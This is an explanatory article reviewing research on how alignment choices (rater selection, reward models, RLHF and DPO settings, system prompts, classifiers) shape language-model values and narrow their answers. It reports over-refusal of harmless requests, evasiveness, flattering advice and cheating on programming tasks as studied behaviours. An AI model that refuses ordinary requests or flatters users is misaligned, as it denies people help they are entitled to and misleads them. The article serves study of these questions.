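# How value choices in aligning language models affect users and communities

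## Where value choices are made when a language model is trained and deployed

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies build assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from these models. Developers call the work of getting an assistant to behave as intended "alignment". Part of that work is engineering, and the rest is deciding what a good answer is, which requests an assistant should decline and how far it should go along with the person asking. People disagree on these points, and the decisions can affect many users. OpenAI and Google each report over 900 million monthly users, according to *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026). Researchers have linked such decisions to effects including more uniform writing, unequal refusals and flattering advice, though some of these effects also have other causes.

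### From base model to assistant

One question can serve as a thread through the whole process: should the law let doctors help terminally ill patients die?

Developers first train a model on a very large collection of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The resulting base model picks up a great deal of language and fact, but it does not reliably answer questions. Timoneda gives the example of someone who types "What is the capital of France?" A base model may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" It might follow the question about assisted dying with more debate topics, or with half a newspaper column for one side. Which continuation is likely depends on the text the developer included or left out. One team might drop forums full of abuse, while another might keep them because some groups write about their own lives in few other places.

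Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Timoneda cites work in which only about 13,000 examples, or even 1,000, were enough to teach a model to follow instructions it had not been trained on. A few writers can therefore shape how an assistant answers. Whoever writes the example answer to the question about assisted dying might lay out the arguments on both sides, or defend one view and give reasons. Both are respectable ways to answer, and the model will apply the pattern it learns to other disputes.

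The developer then gathers preference data, which are records of which of two answers a rater, human or AI, judged better. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, the model wrote between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and human raters ranked them. One rater may prefer an even-handed answer on assisted dying that another finds evasive. How much that disagreement should matter depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles: raters may extend the researchers' own judgement, supply evidence, or exercise a legitimate authority to decide. A developer that sees raters as an extension of itself has good reason to discard ratings that differ from its own, but if the raters hold authority, discarding their ratings looks more like throwing out votes. Developers can mix these two approaches. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) found that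 some hand part of the decision to raters and also test them for agreement with the development team.

Raters cannot read everything a model writes, so the developer trains a reward model on the preference data to give each answer a single score in their place. If sixty raters in a hundred preferred an even-handed answer on assisted dying and forty preferred a frank one, the developer must decide how to turn those opinions into one score. It can let the majority win, give some groups more weight, or train several reward models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the assistant to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model. In both methods the developer also chooses how far the model may move from its starting point. Letting it move further makes its answers on assisted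 dying more consistent and probably narrows the range of answers it gives.

The ratings are often based on a model specification, a developer's written statement of how its model should behave. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic publishes a "constitution". Timoneda points out that a company writing one has to decide which questions have a right answer, which are matters of opinion, and whose views deserve a hearing. A company will probably treat assisted dying as a whole as a matter of opinion. It is less clear how to classify narrower claims within that debate, such as the claim that legal assisted dying puts pressure on disabled patients. The classification determines whether the model should judge the evidence for the claim or give a balanced account of opinions on it.

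Some value choices are made after training. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer, or another company building on the model, places before each conversation. One line telling the model not to share political opinions changes its default behaviour, meaning what it does when the user states no perspective or preference. A debating app and a hospital would probably write different instructions on this. Developers can also add classifiers, which block certain requests before they reach the model, and filters, which change an answer before it reaches the user. A classifier that looks for signs of suicide risk may block a question about assisted dying. A strict threshold protects some people in danger but also turns away students, nurses and relatives who had an ordinary reason to ask. Refusing harmless requests like these is called over-refusal. Tests can estimate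 how many people fall into each group at a given threshold, but deciding how many wrongly refused students are acceptable for each person protected is a value judgement.

### Values under the names of safety and quality

Developers tend to present these decisions as questions of safety ("harmless") or of quality ("helpful"). Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, explains why they are still moral decisions. He divides alignment into a technical part, how to encode values in a system, and a normative part, which values to encode. He doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", the hope of many engineers that they can finish the technical part first and add the values afterwards. The technical method may already favour some values over others. Reinforcement learning maximises a numerical reward, so it fits more easily with moral theories that maximise some good, such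 as utilitarianism, than with theories of rights, which rule out certain acts however much good they would produce.

When a model learns values from data, someone still has to decide whose behaviour or judgements it learns from and whose to leave out. Gabriel argues that people may also be mistaken, so what they choose does not settle what they ought to choose. He wrote before ChatGPT, and mostly about systems that infer goals from behaviour, but his argument applies directly to preference data.

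"Helpful" is no clearer. Gabriel lists six things that a system could align with: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests, or values. Suppose a seriously ill woman asks for the strongest case for assisted dying. Following her instruction means writing the essay. Her intention may be to prepare for a talk with her family. Her past behaviour may reveal a preference for answers that agree with her. Her informed preference might be for a different essay, if she would want one after learning more about pain relief. An assistant that considered her interests might first ask how she is. An assistant aligned with values would do what it ought to do by the standards of an individual or a society. Rater judgements are closest to revealed preferences, which Gabriel criticises for three reasons: people want things that harm them, they have preferences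 about how others should live, and those who have had little learn to expect little.

He proposes looking for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair, rather than for the true morality. He considers an overlapping consensus on human rights, the principles people would choose without knowing their own place in society, and methods for adding up or debating individual views. He finds difficulties with all of them. They also leave much for the developer to decide, since both sides of the assisted dying debate, for example, appeal to human rights.

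Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) give a more critical account in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They read 94 much-cited alignment papers and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. They argue that this practice comes from economics, where theorists infer what people value from what they choose. Much information is lost in that inference, because a rater who cares about the dignity of the dying and one who likes short answers can produce the same data. The finding covers only published research, and companies' internal guidelines may be more careful. The sample also grew out of four technical papers, and the researchers did the scoring themselves. However, a separate review supports the finding. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) sorted 281 papers by what each was trying to align a system to, and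 the label they used most often was "underspecified".

Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, argue that companies decide what counts as harmful or helpful and so gain control over which views a model repeats. Ranking harmlessness against helpfulness is one such choice. *Decoding Alignment* found that harmlessness seems to come first across the models it surveyed, with no extended discussion of why. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which Peter and Devlin quote, conceded that no system can match everyone's preferences at once. If that is right, every assistant involves value choices, and the critics' case is strongest on who makes those choices and how openly.

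### Kinds of effect on people

The standard vocabulary distinguishes allocational from representational harm. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) defines allocational (or allocative) harm as the unfair distribution of resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, among social groups. An assistant that marks down some applicants' CVs causes this kind of harm. Representational harm occurs when a system demeans a group, shows it in a less favourable light than others, or fails to recognise that it exists, for example when an assistant makes every nurse in its stories a woman.

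Of the 146 papers on bias that Blodgett and colleagues surveyed, 21% cited allocational harm as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Researchers often pointed to stereotypes in text and speculated about their effect on hiring. Blodgett and colleagues also argue that calling something "bias" is a moral judgement. Showing that a measured difference between groups is harmful requires an argument about who it harms and why.

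A product can also work worse for some people than for others. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) calls this quality-of-service harm and cites speech recognition, where one study found a word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. People whose words the software got wrong had to change how they talked. The equivalent for a text assistant would be giving a less detailed answer, or refusing needlessly, when someone writes in a dialect or a second language.

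Other effects are visible only across many users. If ten thousand applicants ask the same assistant to improve their cover letters, each may get a better letter while employers get ten thousand similar ones. Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, reserves the term "societal harm" for damage that does not reduce to harm to individuals or groups. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, model a related problem: decision-makers who adopt the same algorithm can make worse decisions overall, even when that algorithm is the more accurate choice for any one of them alone. This can happen because independent judges make different mistakes, so a good candidate whom one overlooks still has a chance with the next. At the extreme, every decision-maker rejects the same people, which *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls outcome homogenisation.

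Uniformity does not prove harm, though, and Raghavan himself has since questioned the case against it. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that a single system could combine many different algorithms and do at least as well as the separate algorithms did.

### Tracing an effect to its source

If a finished assistant favours one side on assisted dying, the lean may come from its pretraining text, its post-training or how it is used. Use matters because the wording of a question, its language and what users have said about themselves all affect the reply. Each source requires a different remedy, but companies disclose too little for outsiders to identify the source from the answer. Researchers have three main study designs for distinguishing between these sources.

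Comparing a base model with its aligned version is the easiest way to see whether post-training changed the values it expresses. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, made this comparison for seven families of models. They described a dispute between two countries, asked which had acted more justifiably, and measured the probability that each model gave to the two possible answers. For Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, the base model was close to even on China, while the chat version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. Post-training evidently changed what the model expresses, but it may not have created the preference because, as Bladon and Bent acknowledge, a base model may have a leaning that the test does not detect. They also suspect that one of their "base" models had already been trained on some instruction data.

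*The Neutral Mask* (2026) also treats post-training as a single step. It compares the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with the Instruct version, which went through several rounds of SFT, selection among generated answers and DPO. Researchers can study the stages of post-training separately when a developer releases the intermediate versions. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) does this with OLMo-2, an open model available after each stage of its training.

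Results from this design do not generalise from one trait to another. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, compared the stances in training texts with those of the resulting models on eight policy issues and found a correlation of 0.88, already present in most base models. This suggests that political stance comes from pretraining, whereas Bladon and Bent's results suggest that favouritism between countries comes from post-training. These findings may both be correct, since they concern different traits. The political study provides weaker evidence of causation because Ceron and colleagues did not alter the texts and retrain the models.

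To find out what effect a training choice has, researchers change it and hold the rest fixed. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained every combination of two base models and two sets of instruction data, three times each to see how much results varied by chance. They tested for 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality". Models that shared a base had more similar biases than models that shared instruction data. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that reward models trained on the same preference data can differ in their values if their base models differ. Those built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words of individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Google's Gemma favored words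 such as "love" and "friends".

Such experiments need open models and a lot of computing, so they mostly use small models. Each experiment shows the effect of a particular swap, which may differ from the effect of a company's private data. The instruction sets that Itzhak and colleagues swapped were general, and data written to change a bias might well have had more effect.

Neither design involves users, so researchers use randomised experiments to study how systems respond to them. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with six deployed systems, using scripted users who were alike except for a randomly assigned political identity. Any systematic difference in the replies must therefore come from that identity. Every system was able to take the user's side on a harmless control topic, pineapple on pizza, so holding back on politics was a matter of policy. The method works on closed products with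 their system prompts and filters in place, so it cannot show whether the model, the system prompt or a filter is responsible for a result, and its results hold only for the releases tested.

Other experiments randomly assign real people to groups and measure how they change. Timoneda cites one by Costello and colleagues, in which conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent. Comparing people who talked to a model with people who did not shows the effect of using AI, rather than the effect of a particular alignment choice. To isolate that choice, researchers have to give the groups assistants that differ only in that respect. Even then, the experiment may miss collective effects, because people in the control group also read letters that others wrote with AI.

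## Whose judgements the training picks up

Most people who shape a model's values do not intend to. A contractor picks the clearer of two answers, or an engineer settles disagreements by majority vote because that is the usual method. These routine decisions can change which opinions the finished assistant expresses.

### The raters behind InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI chose the raters for InstructGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling firm. Candidates took a screening test that measured, among other things, how often they agreed with OpenAI's researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better. The cutoff was around 75% agreement, so people who often disagreed with the researchers were less likely to be hired.

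Of the nineteen contractors who answered a voluntary survey about themselves, three-quarters were under 35, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. To save money, OpenAI had only one person judge most comparisons, so the data usually did not show where a second person would have disagreed.

The contractors also followed instructions from OpenAI, which told them to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. OpenAI asked them to reward "epistemic humility", meaning openness about uncertainty, and the researchers suspected that this unintentionally made InstructGPT evasive. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, for example, the model replied that there was no way to predict it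 accurately and listed several possibilities.

Customers also had an influence, since they supplied most of the prompts for the reward model, and the waiting list for access had started with OpenAI's own employees. The researchers discussed these influences under the heading "Who are we aligning to?" and did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences.

OpenAI checked whether the 40 contractors had unusual tastes. A second group, who had taken no screening test and produced no training data, also strongly preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3. This is somewhat reassuring, but the second group came from the same two firms. Their preference also reveals little about anyone's values, because GPT-3 often did not answer the question.

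That was the practice in 2022. Many of the judgements now come from machines, at least in open research. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) note in *Value Drifts* that widely used preference datasets are often synthetic, with an existing reward model scoring the answers.

### What raters decide when principles run out

Raters, whether human or AI, still have a lot to decide when they apply written principles. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, compare the rater to a judge applying a general law to a particular case. They call this latitude "alignment discretion" and sort pairs of answers by how much discretion each pair requires.

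In a case of *consensus*, at least one principle favours one answer and no principle favours the other. If someone needs the emergency number, "911" is better than "I don't know", and the rater has nothing to decide. In a case of *conflict*, principles favour different answers. "Take an aspirin" is the more helpful reply to a patient, while "See a doctor" fits better with a principle of referring people to experts. The rater has to put one principle first, and the data record only which answer was chosen, without the reason. In a case of *indifference*, no principle favours either answer, so the rater can choose on any ground, such as tone or length.

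Buyl and colleagues applied this scheme to two public safety datasets, one from Anthropic and one from Peking University. They used 21 principles from an earlier project that gathered public input, and GPT-4o judged which answer, if either, each principle favoured. Principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of comparisons. Where there was consensus among the principles, human raters still chose the other answer 29% of the time in Anthropic's data and 14% of the time in Peking University's.

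Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. Neither dataset came with a full list of the principles behind it, so the raters were not breaking rules that anyone had given them. GPT-4o may also have misjudged some of the answers. The three cases are a useful way to think about rating, but the percentages depend on how GPT-4o applied one list of principles.

When values conflicted, raters in Anthropic's data sided most often with rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty, and least often with helpfulness, obedience and protecting free speech. This part of the dataset was about avoiding harm, which probably explains much of the ranking. Even so, a developer who trains on it adopts a low priority for free speech that nobody wrote down.

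It is less clear whether that order reaches the assistant. Reward models that Buyl and colleagues trained on the ratings ranked only 14% to 21% of pairs of principles differently from the raters. For language models trained with those reward models, the figure was between 44% and 71%, so much of the raters' order seems to have been lost in the last step. But the test required the language models to choose between two ready-made answers, and on Anthropic's data the trained Llama model contradicted the consensus about two-thirds of the time. This is worse than chance, which suggests that the model handled the task badly. More broadly, Razeghi (2026) points out in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that such tests cannot show how a model interprets a principle when it writes its own reply, for example by asking a clarifying question.

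### Gaps in written specifications

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for places where model specifications fail to settle what a model should do. They took more than 3,000 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had models write requests in which an answer must favour one value over the other. One request was for an exciting story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift, with no moral lesson.

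They tested twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on over 300,000 of these scenarios. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6). An automated step then matched each model's answer to a point on that scale, and the spread of the scores measured disagreement. In more than 70,000 scenarios, most of the models diverged substantially.

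Zhang and colleagues then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own Model Spec, using three models as judges and taking the majority verdict. One of the judges, OpenAI's o3, was also one of the five models tested. All five models failed the check in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios, but in 5.1% of those where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly with one another. Within that second group, the rate rose from 0.7% where disagreement was lowest to 9.7% where it was highest. The headline finding that violations are 5 to 13 times as common where models disagree is based on these comparisons, so it covers only failures by all five models at once.

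Zhang and colleagues argue that if five quite different answers all break the rules, the rules probably leave no acceptable answer. They did find principles in the specification that contradict each other. But some requests may simply be hard, so that models both disagree about them and get them wrong even where the rules are clear. Each pair of judges agreed only about 70% of the time, partly because they interpreted the principles differently. This disagreement makes the violation rates less certain, though it also supports the view that the wording is ambiguous.

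Where the rules are unclear, models from different companies favour different values. In one study, Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first and Gemini models emotional depth, while OpenAI's models and Grok favoured efficiency. The study used only scenarios designed to force a trade-off, so it does not measure how often these differences matter in ordinary use.

### Who rates, and how the developer counts the ratings

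Few studies vary both the raters and the technical treatment of their ratings. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, varied both, using 1,095 participants from the United States and Germany. Each participant rated five answers on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. All the prompts were about gender. The answers came from a model without safety filtering so that participants would see some objectionable ones.

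Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% higher on emotional awareness than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher than White participants did. These percentages come from an ordinal regression, so they probably describe odds rather than points on the scale. Members of the same group also disagreed a good deal.

Ali and colleagues then trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on different versions of the data. Models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic answers than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberal or White participants' ratings scored about 0.05 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservative or Black participants' ratings. The technical choices also had effects, and the table makes them comparable by showing how much lower the toxicity score was under the first option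 than under the second.

| Options compared | Difference in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings or men's ratings | 0.035 |
| Five-point scale or yes/no scale | 0.044 |
| Keeping every rating or taking the majority vote | 0.084 |
| DPO or GRPO | 0.139 |
| Keeping every rating or using only unanimous ones | 0.203 |

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that scores several answers to the same prompt against one another. The DPO and GRPO models were trained for both emotional awareness and low toxicity.

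Ali and colleagues report that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting, and that the five-point scale reduced it 22% more than the yes/no scale. These percentages are a different kind of ratio from the 18% difference between men and women, so comparing them directly exaggerates the importance of the technical choices relative to the raters. In the table, the choice of scale matters only slightly more than the raters' gender, while the treatment of disagreement and the optimisation method matter considerably more.

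Some of the gap may be due to the amount of data. Participants disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers, so using only unanimous ratings left little to train on. The amount of data probably does not fully explain why majority voting did worse, because averaging also leaves one rating per answer and worked almost as well as keeping every rating. A harder problem is that a lower toxicity score, which GPT-4o-mini assigned here, does not show that a model represents its raters better. Someone who found the original answers harmless might see the less toxic model as overcautious.

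### Which stage of training sets a model's values

SFT may already have largely shaped the values a model expresses before the preference stage begins. Bhatia and colleagues trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and, at intervals during training, asked them questions from a set of 550 on eleven contested topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. The researchers treated the average of these probabilities as the model's value on that topic and called a change in the average "value drift".

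The choice of example answers made a large difference. WildChat is a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that tended to stay neutral or decline to answer. Training on it raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and nearly all of the increase came in the first tenth of training. Alpaca, a synthetic set of everyday tasks, left neutrality almost unchanged and raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Researchers normally use these datasets to teach models to follow instructions. Someone who chose WildChat for its real conversations would also have given their model GPT-3.5's reticence on immigration.

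Preference training on two common datasets then changed the models' stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues describe the effect as "minimal to no value drift", though some of their results show larger shifts. On climate change, the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.20 with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm used in RLHF, and by 0.27 with SimPO, a relative of DPO. Both increases exceed the shift that Alpaca produced on immigration.

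Where preference training had little effect, it was probably because the preferred and rejected answers took similar stances and differed mainly in style, tone or length. To test this, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one supportive and one opposing answer. When they marked the supportive answers as preferred, DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53, while PPO barely changed it. They attribute PPO's small effect to the KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point, and found that a smaller weight β allowed more drift. Engineers usually adjust this weight to keep training stable, but it can also determine how much the preferences change a model's stances.

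There is similar evidence from much larger models. For *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers applied Gemini's SFT data to versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only gone through pretraining. The resulting models behaved very similarly to the finished products in tests of needless refusals, unsafe answers and cheating on programming tasks. The researchers warn against extending this result to other families of models, and they tested safety behaviour rather than moral or political opinions. Behaviour that comes from SFT may still be hard to correct. A companion post, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, reports that filtering out examples with undesirable properties often works poorly.

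These findings seem to conflict with those of Ceron and colleagues, who found that most base models already had political stances. Perhaps pretraining mostly determines which side a model leans towards, and SFT mostly determines how openly it takes a side. Neither study tested this directly.

Pretraining can also affect the preference stage through the reward model, which developers usually build from a language model. Christian and colleagues had reward models score every word in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They found that reward models built on Llama and Gemma differ in their values even after training on the same preference data.

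When Christian and colleagues trained reward models, the gap between those built on Llama and those built on Gemma was widest at the start. In one run it narrowed for about a third of the training, then stopped. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to reduce the gap substantially, and even then both still differed from models built on Qwen. One-word answers are a crude test of values, and the models in these training runs were small. Still, the result means that two companies starting from different models could buy identical ratings and end up rewarding different things.

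Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, asked whose opinions reward models favour. Seven open reward models scored the possible answers to survey questions, including questions from the Pew Research Center's polls of Americans. Elle converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. How close the match was overall depended most on the reward model, but the ranking of the groups was fairly consistent across models. The closest matches were with people from the American South and people with less formal education. Prompting the reward models to adopt a particular group's perspective did not remove the bias.

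This result is surprising if one expects AI to reflect the opinions of educated professionals, but a match doesn't necessarily mean that the reward model favours a group's opinions. A reward model that gives every answer about the same score will match any group whose members are evenly divided. The match also cannot show whether the opinions came from the raters, the base model or the method used to convert scores into percentages.

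### How far raters determine a model's values

Ratings can change what a model expresses, as the experiments by Ali and colleagues and the artificial dataset in *Value Drifts* both show. How much they do so depends on decisions that raters do not make, such as which answers they are shown. The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than the common one that a model has the values of the people who rated its answers. If a rater sees two carefully neutral answers about assisted dying, she cannot teach the model to take a side, whatever she believes. Replacing her with someone of a different age, country or religion would make little difference unless the developer supplied answers that disagreed.

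Recruiting a more representative group of raters is therefore not enough to change a model's values, though it may still be worth doing for other reasons. The developer also chooses the base model, the example answers, the instructions and the rule for combining ratings, and preference training can amplify whatever the majority prefers. These choices deserve at least as much scrutiny as the raters' demographics. However, companies' private preference data may contain sharper contrasts than the public datasets. If so, their raters would have more influence than these studies suggest.

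### When changing one value moves others

Even a deliberate change to one value may have effects that nobody chose. In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) studied this using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include security, power, tradition and hedonism. They wrote scenarios set in different countries and paired each with actions that express or violate a value. Four models judged the actions before and after an intervention that either strengthened security or weakened power, stimulation or hedonism.

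For each value, Chen and Shen recorded how far the model's judgement shifted in every scenario, and calculated how closely the shifts in one value tracked the shifts in another. The "tax" is high when many values move together. Conformity, tradition and security were often the values whose shifts tracked the others most closely. Interventions with similar effects on the target value could have different side effects. When Chen and Shen used DPO to weaken power in a small Qwen model, three saved versions had almost the same gain on the target, between 0.10 and 0.11, but their tax ranged from 0.134 to 0.158.

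The size of these side effects is unclear. Taken literally, the published formula cannot give a score below 1, but all the reported scores are below 0.2, so they must have been calculated differently. The text describes larger gains from SFT than most of the results support. In the results table, SFT's best gain is 0.029 and DPO's is 0.125. Most of the experiments used example prompts rather than training, and only Qwen was trained with SFT and DPO.

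When values shift together, Chen and Shen count it as a drawback, even if a developer might welcome the shift. A model that becomes more concerned with security and also more respectful of tradition may suit some users and annoy others. A developer who tests only for security would not detect the second change.

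## Why preference training narrows a model's answers

When 60% of raters prefer an even-handed answer on assisted dying and 40% prefer a frank one, an assistant fully optimized for the usual training objective, with a common setting, gives the frank answer less than 2% of the time. This follows from the mathematics of RLHF and DPO, and it would happen even if the raters represented the public perfectly.

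The training objective is only one cause. Raters also seem to like familiar text, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can remove much of a model's variety before preference training begins. Researchers often call this loss of variety "mode collapse", because the model keeps giving its most common answer (the mode).

### How a majority becomes near-certainty

In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) derive the effect for a question with two possible answers, A and B, where p is the share of raters who prefer A.

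The developer first fits a reward model to the ratings, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula. It turns the rewards of the two answers, r(A) and r(B), into the probability that a rater prefers A:

p = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Here exp(x) means the constant e, about 2.72, raised to the power x. Rearranging the formula gives

exp(r(A) − r(B)) = p / (1 − p)

If 80% of raters prefer A, the right-hand side is 4. The minority view is still represented at this point, since anyone could calculate the 80/20 split from the two rewards.

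The next step trains the assistant to earn high rewards without moving too far from its starting point, which is usually the model that came out of SFT. Write π(A) for the probability that the trained model gives answer A, and π₀(A) for the same probability before this step. The objective is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

The KL term is the average of log(π/π₀) over the answers that the trained model gives. It is zero if the model has not changed, and it grows as the trained model's probabilities differ more from the original model's. The weight β sets how strongly training penalizes this difference.

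At the best point, shifting a little probability from B to A, or back again, must bring no gain. This requires r − β log(π/π₀) to have the same value for both answers, and rearranging that condition gives

π(A) / π(B) = [π₀(A) / π₀(B)] × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

The Bradley-Terry result can now replace the rewards:

π(A) / π(B) = [π₀(A) / π₀(B)] × [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β)

In Slocum and colleagues' more compact version, an answer's probability after training is proportional to its probability before training times p^(1/β), where p is the share of raters who prefer that answer. DPO has the same optimum.

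Suppose the model starts out equally likely to give answer A or B, and β is 0.1, so the exponent 1/β is 10. If 80% of raters prefer A and 20% prefer B, the ratio is 4, and the trained model gives A 4^10, or about a million, times as often as B. With a 55/45 split, the ratio is about 1.22, which is about 7.4 when raised to the same power, so the model gives A about 88% of the time and B about 12%. The table shows how the trained model would divide its answers at three values of β.

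| Split among raters | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55/45 | 55/45 | 60/40 | 88/12 |
| 60/40 | 60/40 | 69/31 | 98/2 |
| 80/20 | 80/20 | 94/6 | about a million to one |

Developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, according to Slocum and colleagues, so the last column shows the weakest effect in the usual range. At a β of 0.01, even a 55/45 split becomes about 500 million to one.

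The starting model matters most when raters are closely divided. If it gave answer A only a tenth of the time, training on a 55/45 majority for A would raise that to about 45% at β = 0.1, so the minority's answer would still be more common. With an 80/20 majority, the same model would end up giving A almost every time.

Developers often want a model to exaggerate the majority preference. If 80% of raters pick the right answer to a sum, the model should not give a wrong one 20% of the time. Slocum and colleagues make a similar point about careless ratings. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the Anthropic dataset they used, and much of that disagreement is probably random error, which favouring the majority helps to remove. But the formula treats moral disagreements the same way as rating mistakes.

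The formula also describes an ideal model that training may never reach. In *Value Drifts*, for example, PPO barely moved the model trained on one-sided preferences, whereas the formula would predict an extreme shift at a small enough β. Developers may also rescale the rewards, which changes the exponent in the same way as changing β. The formula is a safer guide to the direction and possible strength of training's effect than to how a particular product will behave.

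### Why familiar answers win ties

When raters split exactly evenly, p/(1 − p) is 1 and the formula leaves the starting probabilities unchanged. Training would make a model choose one of two synonyms nearly all the time only if raters lean at least slightly towards one of them, though Slocum and colleagues suggest it would happen even with an even split.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, offer a reason why raters usually would. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have met before, and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Raters may therefore favour the more conventional of two equally good answers, a tendency that the paper calls typicality bias. It models the reward for an answer y as

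r(y) = true quality of y + α × log π₀(y)

The probability π₀(y) stands in for familiarity, because a model that has read a great deal of text assigns high probability to common phrasings. The number α measures how much raters care about familiarity. Putting this reward into the optimum derived above raises the starting probability to a higher power:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality of y / β)

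For equally good answers, the last factor cancels out, and the model favors the more familiar one. If α were 0.5 and β were 0.1, the exponent would be 6. Two equally good jokes that the starting model told in a ratio of 60/40 would then end up at about 92/8, even if no rater disliked the second one.

*Verbalized Sampling* looks for this bias in HelpSteer, a dataset of real ratings that scores each answer for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers, raters tended to give the higher helpfulness score to the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability. The estimate of α was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 and 0.65 using those from another base model, GLM 4.5.

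These estimates are good evidence that the tendency exists, but weaker evidence about how much it matters. Correctness is only one part of quality. Conventional text may also be clearer, in which case the raters were rewarding a real merit. The estimates also use the probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so inserting 0.57 into the formula would not show how far a real model narrows.

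It is less clear that AI raters become biased in this way. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) followed two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through their stages of training. Each version wrote short stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family.

Training made the models' stories more predictable. Measured with a base model from the other family, the stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token for OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% less for Zephyr. Almost all of this change came with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). But training hardly changed how the models judged stories. When they were asked which of two stories was better, no trained model's preference for the more predictable one grew by as much as one percentage point, although the data cannot rule out growth of about five points for the most dissimilar pairs.

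Post-training therefore does not seem to teach an AI rater to reward predictable writing, at least in models of this size. A rater could still have had the bias before post-training. The OLMo-2 base model already slightly favoured predictable stories, and Nik Khah and Bahreini cite earlier work in which fully trained AI judges scored text they could easily predict higher than people did.

When asked which story was more *creative*, the trained judges no longer reliably preferred a story to the same words in random order. One chose the scrambled version 87% of the time. A developer who used such a judge to reward creativity would be training the model on a nearly meaningless signal.

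### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

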